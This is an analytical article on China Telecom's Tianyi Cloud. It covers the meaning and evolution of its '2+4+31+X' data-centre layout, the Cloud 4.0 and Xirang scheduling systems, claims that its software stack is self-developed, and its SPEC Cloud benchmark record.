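# Tianyi Cloud's distributed cloud and its "2+4+31+X" layout

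## What Tianyi Cloud is and what "2+4+31+X" counts

Tianyi Cloud is the cloud computing business of China Telecom, a state-owned Chinese telephone and internet carrier. It rents out servers, storage, networks and software over the internet to government offices, companies and households, from sites across mainland China. China Telecom describes the layout of these sites as "2+4+31+X", meaning two national hubs, four regional centres, 31 provincial nodes and an open number of smaller sites close to users. The formula appears in annual reports, press releases and prize citations, often without explanation, and its terms have changed since China Telecom introduced it in 2017.

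Tianyi Cloud goes by several names. China Telecom called it "e-Surfing Cloud" in the English text of its *Annual Report 2021* and "China Telecom Cloud" in its *Annual Report 2022*. Its website and developer tools use "CTyun". Ma (2024) reported in *China Telecom at forefront of AI and cloud technology* that the official English name had become "State Cloud". These names all refer to the same business, though not always to the same legal company.

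China Telecom set up a cloud computing branch in 2012 and turned it into a separate company, Tianyi Cloud Technology Co., Ltd., on 1 July 2021, with registered capital of RMB 4 billion. In 2026, the trade outlet BTW Media described the company as a third-level company in the state group, below the listed carrier China Telecom, which China Telecommunications Corporation controls. BTW Media also points out that the RMB 120.7 billion of cloud revenue for 2025 covers the whole group, not just Tianyi Cloud Technology.

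Four other state enterprises agreed to buy into the company. Ke Ruiwen, then China Telecom's chairman, wrote in his review for the 2021 annual report that it had signed a framework agreement to issue shares to "four large-scale state-owned enterprises", but he did not name them. Yao (2022), in *天翼云作为国家云的框架基本成型，看好以运营商云为代表的数字新基建投资机会*, a note for the stockbroker Soochow Securities, lists two electronics manufacturers, China Electronics and China Electronics Technology Group, and two companies that manage investments for the state, China Chengtong and China Reform Holdings. The list is second-hand but probably right, because Yao was writing two days after the commission that supervises China's central state enterprises discussed the deal at a meeting. In its report for 2022, China Telecom counted "4 strategic investors" and wrote of "substantial progress" in widening the ownership, which does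 not necessarily mean the sale was complete.

### Pools, cabinets and the eight hubs

Tianyi Cloud sells cloud capacity from resource pools, each a group of servers, storage and network equipment at one location. The equipment sits in data centre racks called cabinets, and operators commonly give the size of a data centre as a number of cabinets. A carrier can also rent cabinets to customers who bring their own machines. China Telecom reports revenue from this business separately, under "IDC" (internet data centre). In 2021 it was RMB 31.6 billion, compared with RMB 27.9 billion for the cloud.

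An edge site is a small installation near users or on a customer's premises that reduces delay or keeps data local. Since 2021, China Telecom has called the whole arrangement a distributed cloud, meaning a public cloud that runs in many locations under a single control system. The company calls the architecture Cloud 4.0.

General-purpose computing is capacity on ordinary processors, which run websites, databases and office systems. "Intelligent computing" is the Chinese term for capacity on accelerators, the graphics processors and similar chips that train and run AI models. Chinese operators often state capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) per second. A chip can usually do far more of these operations per second at low numerical precision than at high precision, so two EFLOPS figures are comparable only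 at the same precision. The glossary in China Telecom's 2021 report defines EFLOPS without specifying a precision.

The geography behind the formula partly follows a government plan. In early 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning ministry, and other departments approved the last pieces of "East Data, West Computing", a project to send computing work from the crowded east to data centres in the west. The project concentrates building in eight hub nodes, with ten clusters of data centres planned inside them. Four hubs lie around large populations: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Chengdu-Chongqing is also in the west, so "western hub" is ambiguous, which matters for the arithmetic further on.

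### The terms one by one

The fullest explanation of "2+4+31+X" is in a newspaper article that Tianyi Cloud republished on its site in January 2023, Tianyi Cloud's *共铸国云 智领未来丨天翼展翅,铸强国之云* (2023). An earlier post, Tianyi Cloud's *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022), adds the kind of work each group of sites is meant to handle. The following reading combines the two.

The 2 stands for data-centre parks in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. Tianyi Cloud describes them as national bases for storage, backup and offline analysis, work that can be done at some distance from the user.

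The 4 stands for "central clouds" in four populous regions, intended for work where people notice delays, such as video and online shopping. Three of the regions have the same names as government hubs. The fourth is Chengdu-Chongqing in the 2022 post, which matches the hub, but Sichuan-Shaanxi-Chongqing in the 2023 article, which adds Shaanxi province.

The 31 stands for regional clouds in important cities of mainland China's 31 provinces, autonomous regions and directly governed municipalities.

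X is the layer nearest the user. The 2023 article explains it as edge clouds for more than 300 cities, on a standard of "one city, one pool". The article describes this work as under way, with such pools in just over 160 cities by June 2022.

Some versions add an O at the end. China Telecom's 2021 annual report uses "2+4+31+X+O" without defining the O in its glossary. The 2023 article defines it as nodes in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Tianyi Cloud's summer 2022 post, *中国电信天翼云联手两大国资央企荣获优秀方案成果奖* (2022), is consistent with this reading because it calls the version with the O a "global" layout.

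Each term in "2+4+31+X" works at a different scale (a park, a group of provinces, a province, a city), so the terms overlap and "2+4+31" does not mean 37 separate places. Inner Mongolia and Guizhou are in the 2 and also among the 31. Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei make up one of the 4 and three of the 31.

### How the formula changed

The oldest form is "2+31+X". Tianyi Cloud's *百年央企开疆扩土* (2017), a report from a Beijing cloud computing conference that June, presents it as new that year. The 2 already stood for "ultra-large" bases in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. The 31 stood for planned resource pools in every province, which the company was only starting to set up. X meant private clouds and content delivery nodes (servers that keep copies of popular material near its audience) in smaller cities.

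The 4 was added later. In a March 2022 post welcoming East Data, West Computing, Tianyi Cloud dated "2+4+31+X" back to 2020. Sixteen days later, China Telecom published its 2021 results using the formula with an O at the end. The O appeared again in the annual report for 2022, but a Tianyi Cloud engineer left it out in a January 2025 speech in Guangzhou, giving the formula as "2+4+31+X", as reported in Tianyi Cloud's *粤”上云端,天翼云助力广州开启数智发展新篇章* (2025). Because both forms were in use in March 2022, the O is better read as an optional suffix for the overseas sites than as a stage in the layout's growth. Its absence in 2025 is not evidence that Tianyi Cloud had withdrawn from abroad.

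By February 2026 the first number had changed. World Internet Conference's *Growth Potential award-winning enterprise*, a prize citation for Tianyi Cloud, gives the layout as "4+4+31+X". It does not list the places, but BTW Media does, reporting from Tianyi Cloud's own infrastructure page: the first 4 is Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, and the second 4 is the same set of populous regions as before, with Shaanxi included in the last of them. So the newer formula does add exactly the two government hubs that the older one had left out of its leading terms. (The citation also mentions a "2+3+7+X". That is a separate layout for AI computing.)

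The step from 2 to 4 is a change in the rank of Gansu and Ningxia, not a doubling. Tianyi Cloud already included both provinces in its layout in March 2022, under "31+X". China Telecom may well have built a good deal in both since then, but the new formula would be the same if it had built very little.

China Telecom wrote in its 2021 report that its layout was "highly consistent" with the national plan for data centres, and Tianyi Cloud said much the same. The older version of the layout does match the plan for six of the eight hubs, in part from early on, because China Telecom had its Inner Mongolia and Guizhou bases by 2017. The claim meant very little for Gansu and Ningxia at the time, because the 31 covers every province on the mainland and would have included the last two hubs wherever the government put them.

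### Three ways to misread it

China Telecom applies the formula to more than one thing. In 2017 the formula described resource pools, which are Tianyi Cloud's product. In the 2021 annual report, it appears in a sentence about data-centre sites and cabinets. China Telecom's *2021 Annual Results* (2022), the accompanying investor slides, lists it under the construction and operation of data centres, with the cloud in a separate box. A year later the company called it a layout of "computing power".

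Counting data centres as cloud pools overstates the size of Tianyi Cloud, because a building may be full of other companies' servers and hold no Tianyi Cloud pool. BTW Media makes the same point about the 700-odd data centres that Tianyi Cloud claims on its infrastructure page, noting that a data centre is not a cloud region where a customer can order a server. A single node can also span several buildings. The South China node that Tianyi Cloud launched at the Guangzhou event in January 2025 is spread over three facilities, two in Guangzhou and one in neighbouring Foshan.

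The formula lists places, though people also take it for a measure of size. A park in Inner Mongolia would add one to the 2 whether it had a thousand cabinets or a hundred thousand. Even the number of sites is a poor guide to capacity. China Telecom reported "more than 700" data-centre sites for both 2021 and 2022, while its cabinets rose from 470,000 to 513,000, or about 9 per cent. The site count in the 2026 account is still "more than 700".

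No published definition fixes a number for X. China Telecom's report for 2022 gave three figures that could be X: more than 240 cities with a pool of their own, more than 800 edge computing nodes, and more than 3,000 edge data centres. By June 2024, according to Tianyi Cloud's *2024首届算力之都开发者大会隆重举行,天翼云携手宁夏共建“中国算力之都* (2024), the pools had reached 280 cities and the edge nodes had passed 1,000. Each of these two series is useful on its own, but comparing the 240 cities of 2022 with the 1,000 nodes of 2024 would wrongly suggest a fourfold expansion. What X covers has also changed. It began as private clouds and content delivery nodes, became a city-by-city programme of public pools, and is private clouds and content delivery again in the infrastructure page that BTW Media describes.

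### What the 2021 cabinet figures imply

A list of places does not show how capacity is distributed among them. This is easiest to see for 2021, because China Telecom published two regional shares of the same total, the 470,000 cabinets serving customers at the end of that year. According to the annual report, "nearly 80%" of the cabinets were in the four populous regions. According to the slides for investors, 82 per cent were in all eight hubs. Both figures date from 17 March 2022.

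The remaining hubs' share can be found by subtraction if both figures are right and the four regions cover the same areas as the hubs of the same names. If "nearly 80%" means 79%, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia together held 3%, or about 14,000 cabinets. Any value from 78% to just under 80% gives a total of roughly 10,000 to 19,000. At 79%, the populous regions averaged about 93,000 cabinets each and the four outlying hubs about 3,500. The formula used at the time nevertheless listed two of those outlying hubs first.

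This is a surprising result for bases that the company had called ultra-large in 2017, and several things could upset it.

The most serious problem concerns the regions' boundaries. The subtraction fails if the "four key regions" covered a wider area than the four hubs, and China Telecom has defined its fourth region both with and without Shaanxi. If 5 per cent of the cabinets were in Shaanxi, and the company counted them in the regional figure but not in the hub figure, the four populous hubs would have held 74 per cent and the outlying four 8 per cent instead of 3. The annual report uses the name Chengdu-Chongqing for the region, which makes this particular error less likely, but it does not list the cities or counties included in any of the regions.

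Cabinets "serving customers" plainly include those let to outside tenants, but may not include those filled with Tianyi Cloud's own servers. If they do not, the figures could miss much of what the two western parks were for. Cabinets also differ in how much equipment and power they hold, so a share of cabinets is only a rough guide to a share of computing.

In the same slides, China Telecom put the split of its data centres' computing power between eastern and western China at 7 to 3, with a shift to 6 to 4 planned. A 30 per cent share in the west can be consistent with 3 per cent in the outlying hubs, because the west also includes Chengdu-Chongqing and provinces with no hub, such as Yunnan and Xinjiang. About 18 per cent of the cabinets were outside all eight hubs. If the 7-to-3 split also held for cabinets, Chengdu-Chongqing must have had at least 9 per cent of the national total, even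 if all of those were in the west. That is plausible for a region with two of China's largest cities. If all three figures are right, most of China Telecom's western computing power was outside the remote hubs that people usually associate with East Data, West Computing.

China Telecom reported 513,000 cabinets for the end of 2022 and named the eight hubs as the focus of construction, but it did not break the total down by region. If the subtraction for 2021 is sound, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia together had at most about 12 per cent of the cabinets at the end of 2022, even if all 43,000 additional cabinets went to them.

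In March 2022, Tianyi Cloud expected the share in the eight hubs to reach 85 per cent by the end of 2025. That is only three points above the 2021 figure, and China Telecom could reach it by building in Shanghai and Beijing alone. According to BTW Media, the 2026 infrastructure page gives the number of data centre sites in each province, but a site can be of any size.

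## How Cloud 4.0 places work across the sites

Since November 2021, Tianyi Cloud has used the name Cloud 4.0 for the software and networks that place customers' work at the sites listed in its layout formula. Cloud 4.0 is partly engineering and partly branding, and the branding spread faster than the engineering.

Tianyi Cloud's product page advertises a "fully upgraded" architecture. At a May 2022 launch event, the company summed up the upgrade in slogans such as "one cloud, many forms", "one cloud, many chips" and "unified scheduling". These are hard to check because almost any cloud with a central control panel could use them. A post from that November (Tianyi Cloud, 2022) is more useful because it lists what the engineers changed.

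The main change was to the cloud platform software, which creates virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server) and decides which server each one runs on. The new version can manage several availability zones together and tens of thousands of servers. Tianyi Cloud says the largest cluster the software can manage grew more than tenfold, so the older version could presumably manage only a few thousand servers. The company also put its public, private and edge clouds on the same core software, added support for more processor families, and moved the overhead of running virtual machines from the main processors to add-on cards.

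These changes did not reach every site in 2021, so the date of the upgrade does not show which platform a particular pool runs. A year after the launch, the new platform was running in Jiangsu, Guangxi, Hunan, Shanghai and some other places, in hybrid clouds and for China Telecom's own IT systems. Tianyi Cloud said the public pools of the regional centres and provinces would come next. Its multi-zone node in Guangdong did not open until January 2025.

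### The four tiers and the network between them

Tianyi Cloud reported that its developer Li Guanghui described four tiers of computing in a January 2025 speech in Guangzhou: centre, province, edge and device. These tiers do not exactly match the "2+4+31+X" formula, because the centre seems to cover both the national hubs and the regional centres, and the formula has no term for devices.

According to the product page, the centre tier consists of very large regions with several availability zones. It suits work that needs many machines in one place, especially training AI models. In *解码中国电信AI范式革命*, a report for the trade newspaper IT Times, Qian and Hao (2026) list China Telecom pools of ten thousand accelerators in Ningxia, Tianjin, Shanghai and northern Guangdong.

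The provincial tier keeps systems and data within the customer's own province. China Telecom has also started to run AI models there. Its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* mentions provincial pools in Beijing and Jiangsu for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). Storage is arranged similarly, with national centres in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, a node in each province and smaller nodes at the edge.

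China Telecom's own edge sites are in telephone exchanges and other equipment rooms. In August 2022, Tianyi Cloud counted nearly 800 edge nodes on China Telecom's network and 28 on other carriers' networks. That May, Tianyi Cloud (2022) had reported more than 600 content delivery nodes of its own in over 230 cities. The two counts probably overlap, because the company describes its edge cloud as a cross between a cloud and a content delivery network.

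The device tier is the vaguest of the four. The product page mentions "cloud computers", desktops that run in a data centre and appear on a simple terminal. Tianyi Cloud also sells the iBox, which runs image-recognition models on camera and sensor data, but lists it as an edge product.

At the May 2022 launch, Jiang Feng, China Telecom's chief cloud computing expert, said that customers could put work on their own premises, at the edge or in a central cloud, and still see "one cloud". So the customer normally chooses the tier. A separate platform, Xirang, handles automatic placement.

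China Telecom divides the cloud's network into three parts: from the user to a computing site, between sites, and inside a site. The links between distant sites run over the carrier's backbone, where distance sets a minimum delay that software can't remove. Light in ordinary optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a 2,000 km route adds about 10 milliseconds each way, or 20 milliseconds per round trip, plus any delay from equipment along the way.

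The same rule helps check published delay figures. In its results for 2025, China Telecom put the delay between the eight hubs at less than 12 milliseconds, without specifying whether this was one-way or round trip. But the Beijing and Guangdong hubs are more than 1,600 km apart in a straight line, so a round trip between them takes at least 16 milliseconds. The figure must be either one-way or an average over the pairs of hubs. If it is one-way, a round trip could take up to 24 milliseconds. In May 2026, the news site Huanqiu reported a looser national figure, a "20-millisecond circle" around the eight hubs.

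### Three zones in Guangzhou and Foshan

The South China node is an example of a large region. Tianyi Cloud and China Telecom's Guangdong branch made each of its three facilities (the Southern Base, the Minke park and the Runze site) an availability zone. Together, the sites have room for ten thousand servers and up to about a million processor cores, or about 100 cores per server, which is plausible for a modern machine with two processors. These figures are for a full node, and the announcement does not give the number of servers installed at the opening.

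The zones have to be close together. If 50 km of fibre separates two of them, a round trip takes half a millisecond, so a database can wait for the second zone to confirm each change before it reports the change as saved. If the zones were 2,000 km apart, each change would wait at least 20 milliseconds, and a program that makes its changes one after another could make at most 50 a second.

This arrangement protects customers against a fire or power cut in one building, provided they run their software in at least two zones. A flood across the whole Pearl River Delta, or a fault in control software that all the zones share, could still affect every zone. At the launch, Liang Ying of Tianyi Digital Life, a China Telecom company, credited a multi-zone set-up with better fault isolation and lower costs, but the published account includes no outage or cost figures.

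### ECX and iStack

Tianyi Cloud's two main edge products differ in where they are managed from. ECX (Edge Cloud X) offers virtual machines at sites near users, while its management platform stays in the central cloud. Customers can share a node or have Tianyi Cloud build a dedicated one. ECX gives them low latency without requiring them to run a machine room.

iStack is a complete cabinet of servers with the cloud software already on it. Tianyi Cloud installs it in a carrier's equipment room or wherever the customer wants, and can supply it as a private cloud with a local management platform. A hospital or government office might choose it to keep both its data and the controls on the premises.

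The phrase "one cloud" is therefore not entirely literal. A private iStack with local management runs much the same software as the public cloud, but for its owner it is effectively a separate cloud. An ECX customer, by contrast, depends on the connection to the centre. If it fails, machines already running at the edge may well keep running, but the customer might not be able to start new ones.

### Three jobs, three places

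Suppose that a city is 2,000 km from the national hub and has three jobs to place.

The first is a government database that must stay in the city. This rules out the hub, however cheap it is, and leaves an iStack in the government's own machine room or a shared pool in the city. The iStack gives more control, but a single cabinet has no second zone to fall back on, so the city would need a backup at another permitted site. If the data only had to stay in the province, the provincial node would probably be better because it has more spare machines. The application that uses the database should stay near it rather than move to the hub. If a web page needs 50 database queries in sequence, the distance to the hub would add 50 × 20 milliseconds, or one second, to its load time.

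Where a video service should run depends on the kind of video. An extra 20 milliseconds hardly matters for a film, because the player buffers several seconds in advance. It matters more for a remotely controlled camera or a cloud game, where the user sees the result of each action only after a round trip to the server, so these belong at the edge or in a nearby region.

Films belong at the edge for a different reason, the volume of traffic. The news site China.com (2026), in *算力调度、智能传输、星辰大模型*, puts a conventional high-definition stream at about 3.6 megabits per second. At that rate, 100,000 viewers would draw 360 gigabits per second from the hub, or nine-tenths of a 400-gigabit link. If an edge site in the city stores a copy, each film needs to cross the backbone only once. Rarely watched films are better left at the provincial node because they would fill a small edge site.

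An overnight batch job, such as recalculating a year's electricity bills, can go to the hub, because nobody is waiting for each answer and a remote site may have cheaper power and space. However, moving the data there can take too long. Sending 100 terabytes over a dedicated line of 10 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours, so the job could not start before morning. Even 36 terabytes would take eight hours, leaving no time that night for the computing. The hub is a good choice if the input is small or already in one of the western storage centres, but otherwise the provincial node is safer.

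### How Xirang matches a job to a site

Tianyi Cloud launched Xirang in May 2022 to manage edge, central and third-party capacity. By December 2024, according to Tianyi Cloud, the name covered a wider platform that also trains and runs AI models. Tianyi Cloud's current product documentation lists scheduling across sites as one of three products under the Xirang name, so a claim about "Xirang" may not be about moving work between sites.

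In a talk that Tianyi Cloud summarised in August 2024, Hu Jianfeng, the head of the product line, gave the fullest account of how the scheduling works.

Xirang can discover capacity only at sites that someone has already registered through a plug-in, which gives different clouds and bare servers a standard way to connect. A gateway then provides a secure network path to the site and lets several customers share it. Xirang measures capacity on a common scale so that it can compare different kinds of machines, and it monitors the state of the sites and the network.

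The next step is to match the job to a site. According to Tianyi Cloud's documentation for its scheduling product, the customer picks a type of job (general-purpose, AI or supercomputing), enters requirements such as a region, chip model or price, and selects a policy. Hu listed policies for performance, cost, lowest delay, carbon and the best overall result. The policy can change which site is chosen, because the site with the cheapest electricity might be in Ningxia while the one with the lowest delay might be in the next street.

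Xirang then sets up computing and network resources together and directs services according to performance, quality and cost. It queues individual jobs, some of which can share machines with live services. It also coordinates moving data to the chosen site, which Hu called "data follows computing".

A customer can look for the connection, selection and policy functions in the product, but claims about speed need more care. According to a commentary that Tianyi Cloud republished in June 2024, new policies take effect across the whole network within milliseconds. A signal needs 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km, so for a national network this can only mean tens of milliseconds. A quick decision about where to place work also doesn't guarantee that the work starts quickly, as the 22-hour transfer shows.

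The commentary also describes Xirang as sensing the network "in real time" but gives no interval. In *Research on dynamic latency-aware scheduling for wide-area distributed computing*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), from the rival carrier China Unicom and a state institute, describe their own scheduler, which measures backbone delay every 30 seconds. This interval is short enough for choosing a site for a job lasting hours, but too long for reacting to brief congestion.

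Version 2.0 appeared in 2026. According to China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), it supports more than 20 types of chip and uses 16 algorithms to schedule computing, networks and AI models together. In July, Qian and Hao put the number of chip types at 12, but they counted only mainstream Chinese AI chips.

The inclusion of models is probably the more important change. It suggests that a customer can ask for a model's answer instead of a machine and let Xirang choose the site. A service in Lianyungang, a port city in Jiangsu, already works roughly like this. Businesses there buy tokens, the small units of text by which AI providers charge, and do not choose a server. The Yangtse Evening Post (2026), in *“悟空-息壤”公共服务平台落地连云港海州*, gives the sizes of the two pools behind the service as 6,800 PFLOPS for China Telecom's provincial pool and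 at least 1,000 PFLOPS for a local one, which a separate company, Jiangsu Wukong, undertook to provide. The article does not specify the numerical precision for these figures. The local pool is a rare city-level site with a published size, though it is an AI facility and probably much larger than a typical edge node.

### What limits the scheduling

Lianyungang is also an example of how Xirang gets access to machines that China Telecom does not own. The two companies agreed to build and run the service together. A plug-in can connect another owner's servers, but each new owner requires another agreement on the price, whose jobs go first and who is responsible for a failure.

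Chips are a harder technical problem. A program compiled for one family of processors does not run directly on another, and AI software written for one maker's accelerators usually needs changes before it runs well on another's. Xirang can find an idle machine in milliseconds, but if the machine has a different kind of chip, the job can use it only if someone has already adapted the software. The number of supported chips therefore matters less than whether a particular model runs on a particular chip.

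The 2024 commentary said that Xirang had overcome the barriers between owners, chips and regions. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (January 2026) that capacity was still hard to find, move and use well across all three. It described the existing networks as divided by industry and region. The institute's *智能算力服务研究报告* (April 2026) listed network transfer and the matching of supply to demand among the constraints on AI computing. The commentary and the institute can both be right if Xirang solved the problem only for sites that had joined it. But Tianyi Cloud also sells private copies of Xirang to run regional networks, and these could become isolated too unless someone connects them.

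The industry ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting computing capacity, set targets for scheduling across owners, chips and regions by 2026 and for basic nationwide connection of public capacity under common standards by 2028. On 28 August 2026, Tianyi Cloud and some 20 other operators joined a national scheduling platform. *天翼云入驻全国一体化算力网监测调度试验验证平台*, a very favourable article about the company in the People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026), still described the platform as one for testing and verification, with large-scale commercial use to follow.

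## How to check what is self-developed in the software stack

China Telecom describes much of the software that runs these sites as "self-developed". The Chinese term, 自研, can mean that a company wrote a program from scratch, or that its engineers now develop and release a program that other people mostly wrote. The first is a claim about originality and the second is about control, so they need different evidence. A reader can check where the code came from, who could maintain it alone, what outside evaluators examined and how the product performed in published tests.

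### The layers of the stack

Servers and their processors are at the bottom of the stack. Tianyi Cloud's published tests ran on Huawei Kunpeng, Intel Xeon and Phytium processors. Phytium belongs to the state group China Electronics.

CTyunOS is the operating system on each server and divides the processor, memory and disks among programs. TeleCloudOS, one level up, is the cloud platform that runs customers' virtual machines across many servers. It is easy to confuse with CTyunOS because China Telecom calls it a "cloud operating system". TeleDB is a database that applications such as billing systems use to store and search records.

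In 2021 the platform was called CloudOS 4.0. TeleCloudOS 4.0, which Tianyi Cloud had benchmarked by April 2023, is very probably the same product line, because the version number and function match. In its results for the first half of 2026, China Telecom reported that it had launched version 5.0 for AI work. The speed record in the same report belongs to version 4.0.

### Where the code came from

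Tianyi Cloud calls CTyunOS self-developed and based on openEuler in the same sentence of its Cloud 4.0 product page. openEuler is an open-source version of Linux that Huawei released in January 2020 and gave to a Chinese foundation, OpenAtom, in November 2021. According to Wikipedia's *EulerOS*, Huawei's own commercial version was based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, an American product.

Many other companies sell or run their own versions of openEuler. The openEuler project lists CTyunOS alongside systems from SUSE, Kylin and UnionTech, and its *China Mobile Cloud* describes a version that China Telecom's rival China Mobile uses.

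Tianyi Cloud added its own features to CTyunOS. Huanqiu's *天翼云CTyunOS成功入选中央国家机关2024年度操作系统采购名单* mentions a new way of scheduling processes in the kernel (the core of the operating system), a memory manager, a virtualisation engine, a security framework called CTForge and support for Chinese encryption standards. openEuler credits CTyunOS with raising the platform's overall performance by more than 10 per cent, but does not describe the test. Comparing the CTyunOS source packages with the openEuler release they are based on would better show how much Tianyi Cloud changed.

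TeleCloudOS is harder to trace. China Telecom builds its public and private clouds on OpenStack, an open-source project for building clouds, according to an entry in the project's directory. The entry's company profile includes a 2016 ranking, so the entry probably describes an older platform. A later article in Superuser, the magazine of the foundation behind OpenStack, presents Tianyi Cloud as a model for combining OpenStack with openEuler on several kinds of chip. Huawei Central reported that China Telecom's engineers had also helped move an OpenStack release to openEuler.

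None of this shows how much OpenStack code is left in TeleCloudOS 4.0. But the 2026 benchmark entry lists the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, as KVM, which is part of the ordinary Linux kernel. So the "self-developed" virtualisation engine may well be the software around KVM.

TeleDB is a family of databases. Tianyi Cloud (2023) described its growth from one engine to several, including MySQL and PostgreSQL, two of the most widely used open-source databases. In December 2021, the company launched another version built on openGauss, an open-source database from Huawei (Tianyi Cloud, 2021). To check the claim that TeleDB is self-developed, a reader therefore needs to know which product and version it refers to.

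The additions to the database are more substantial. ITPUB's *How TeleDB Evolved from Centralized to Native Distributed Architecture* describes a move from running the database on one machine to dividing the data and work among many. This creates problems that a single machine does not have. For example, two transactions on different servers can each wait for the other to release a record, and neither server has enough information to detect the deadlock on its own. Tianyi Cloud (2024) described its own mechanism for handling such deadlocks at a PostgreSQL conference, along with a shared memory cache and three storage engines for different kinds of query.

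### Who could maintain it alone

Open-source licences generally let a company keep, change and redistribute code it already has, even if the original developers stop work, but the company loses repairs and improvements from others. Control of the software therefore depends on having engineers who can find a security hole, write or adapt a repair, rebuild the system and deliver it to thousands of servers.

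Tianyi Cloud appears to have the tools to build and maintain CTyunOS itself. At a December 2023 conference, its operating-system developer Wang Lin described an in-house system for building and releasing CTyunOS, a pipeline that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, and a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a product). Tianyi Cloud also counted more than 400 pull requests, or proposed code changes, to openEuler. That is a sign of real participation, although a pull request may change only one line. The dates of CTyunOS security updates would be more informative, particularly for a version that openEuler no longer supports.

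Tianyi Cloud began replacing CentOS, a free version of Red Hat's operating system, before Red Hat ended support for CentOS 7 in June 2024. It had 30,000 installations of CTyunOS by August 2022. It made the change with openEuler's migration tools, which can convert a server in place within two hours. This shows that Tianyi Cloud can leave a supplier before support ends, though it did so by moving to another shared project, openEuler.

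Tianyi Cloud (2024) ran a database benchmark on CentOS 7.9 in December 2024, more than five months after support for it ended, so the replacement was not universal.

The risk for TeleDB depends on the engine. Oracle, an American company, owns MySQL, while PostgreSQL has no single owner. In July 2024, the source code of Greenplum, a database based on PostgreSQL, disappeared from its official GitHub page. Tianyi Cloud (2024) then warned customers about open-source projects that change their terms and offered TeleDB as a replacement. The warning is fair, but it also applies to some of the open-source software TeleDB is built on.

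China Telecom says it has used TeleDB in its core systems for more than ten years. A telephone company that depends on a database for that long must have people who can repair it. This long use is probably better evidence that the company controls the software than any of the product's awards.

### What the national assessment covers

CTyunOS and TeleDB have both passed China's national "security and reliability" assessment. Two state bodies, the China Information Security Evaluation Center and the National Confidential Technology Evaluation Center, run the assessment. According to ITPUB's *How the Fourth National Database Test Reshapes China's Domestic DB Competition* (2026), their list of 26 May 2026 added 23 databases. The higher of the assessment's two levels, Level II, has stricter requirements for security compliance, availability, fault recovery and data integrity.

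dbaplus Community's *16 Chinese Database Vendors, 23 Products* gives the TeleDB version as 5.1.9. ITPUB names the products that reached Level II, including Huawei's GaussDB and ZTE's GoldenDB, and TeleDB is not among them. It presumably passed at Level I.

A pass lasts three years and matters mainly for sales, because a product without one can lose access to government and critical-infrastructure contracts. CTyunOS was included on the central government's 2024 purchasing list for operating systems. In an article about that list that mentions the DeepSeek boom of early 2025, Huanqiu reported that CTyunOS already had a pass. China Telecom listed a pass among its achievements for 2025. These could be the same pass or passes for two versions of the product, so a buyer should ask for the version number and the expiry date.

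The pass does not establish who wrote the code. The China Information Security Evaluation Center has offered a separate assessment for that since at least 2017. Its white paper *信息技术产品自主原创测评业务白皮书* (2017) describes how it tests the "independent originality" of IT products. A pass in that assessment would be much stronger evidence of originality.

Cloud platforms go through another process, the government's security assessment of cloud services, which covers development, supply chains, access control, maintenance and disaster recovery. In May 2023, Tianyi Cloud announced that Anhui province's government cloud had passed at the "enhanced" level. That result applies to one installation and how its staff run it, not to every site that uses TeleCloudOS.

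### The SPEC Cloud record

China Telecom reported in August 2026 that its "ARM cloud platform" had set a world record in SPEC Cloud testing. SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is an industry body that publishes results from vendors. SPEC (2026) does list TeleCloudOS 4.0 with a score of 168.2 on Phytium's S5000C-E processor, and Phytium (2026) advertises the same figure.

The benchmark runs many copies of two applications, one that reads and writes a database and one that sorts data into clusters. Tianyi Cloud explained after an earlier test that the overall score is the sum of the scores of all valid copies. A larger set of servers can score higher because it can run more copies. "Relative scalability" measures how well performance holds up as copies are added.

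The table compares the record with Tianyi Cloud's results in SPEC (2023) and SPEC (2025), and with two recent rivals from SPEC's lists for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The score per copy is the score divided by the number of copies.

| Quarter | Platform | Processor | Copies | Score | Score per copy | Relative scalability | Mean set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
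| Q2 2023 | TeleCloudOS 4.0 | Kunpeng 920 | 53 | 63.0 | 1.19 | 97.8% | 41 s |
| Q2 2025 | TeleCloudOS 4.0 | Kunpeng 920 | 125 | 148.6 | 1.19 | 89.0% | 29 s |
| Q4 2025 | ICP 3.7, Shandong University | Kunpeng 920 | 136 | 153.7 | 1.13 | 95.2% | 30 s |
| Q1 2026 | InCloudOS V8, Inspur | Hygon | 126 | 154.9 | 1.23 | 91.6% | 27 s |
| Q2 2026 | TeleCloudOS 4.0 | Phytium S5000C-E | 160 | 168.2 | 1.05 | 85.9% | 47 s |

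Tianyi Cloud's total was 8.6 per cent higher than Inspur's, but it ran 27 per cent more copies. Its score per copy and its scalability were the lowest of the five, and its virtual machines took the longest to set up. Its total rose from 63.0 in 2023 to 148.6 in 2025 entirely because it ran more copies.

Good software can fit more copies onto the same machines, so the number of copies partly reflects the quality of the software. To separate the software's contribution from the hardware's, a reader needs the number of servers. SPEC's summary omits this number, but a reader can look for it in the full disclosure behind each result. One such disclosure (SPEC, 2019) gives the number of computing servers and their model, memory and network cards.

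"World record" also suggests more competition than there was. SPEC (2024) listed only 15 results for this benchmark by August 2024, 14 from Chinese organisations and one from South Korea. None came from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Alibaba. Every test ran on a private cluster, so the results do not measure the public sites in the "2+4+31+X" layout.

Tianyi Cloud's earlier "world first", in 2023, was narrower still, because its score of 63.0 was the best among ARM clusters with nine computing servers. It was 55.6 per cent above second place, a margin that matches the 40.5 scored by ZStack, a platform from a Shanghai company. China Telecom also claimed first place for scalability among all samples, but SPEC published an Inspur result of 99.4 per cent in the same quarter.

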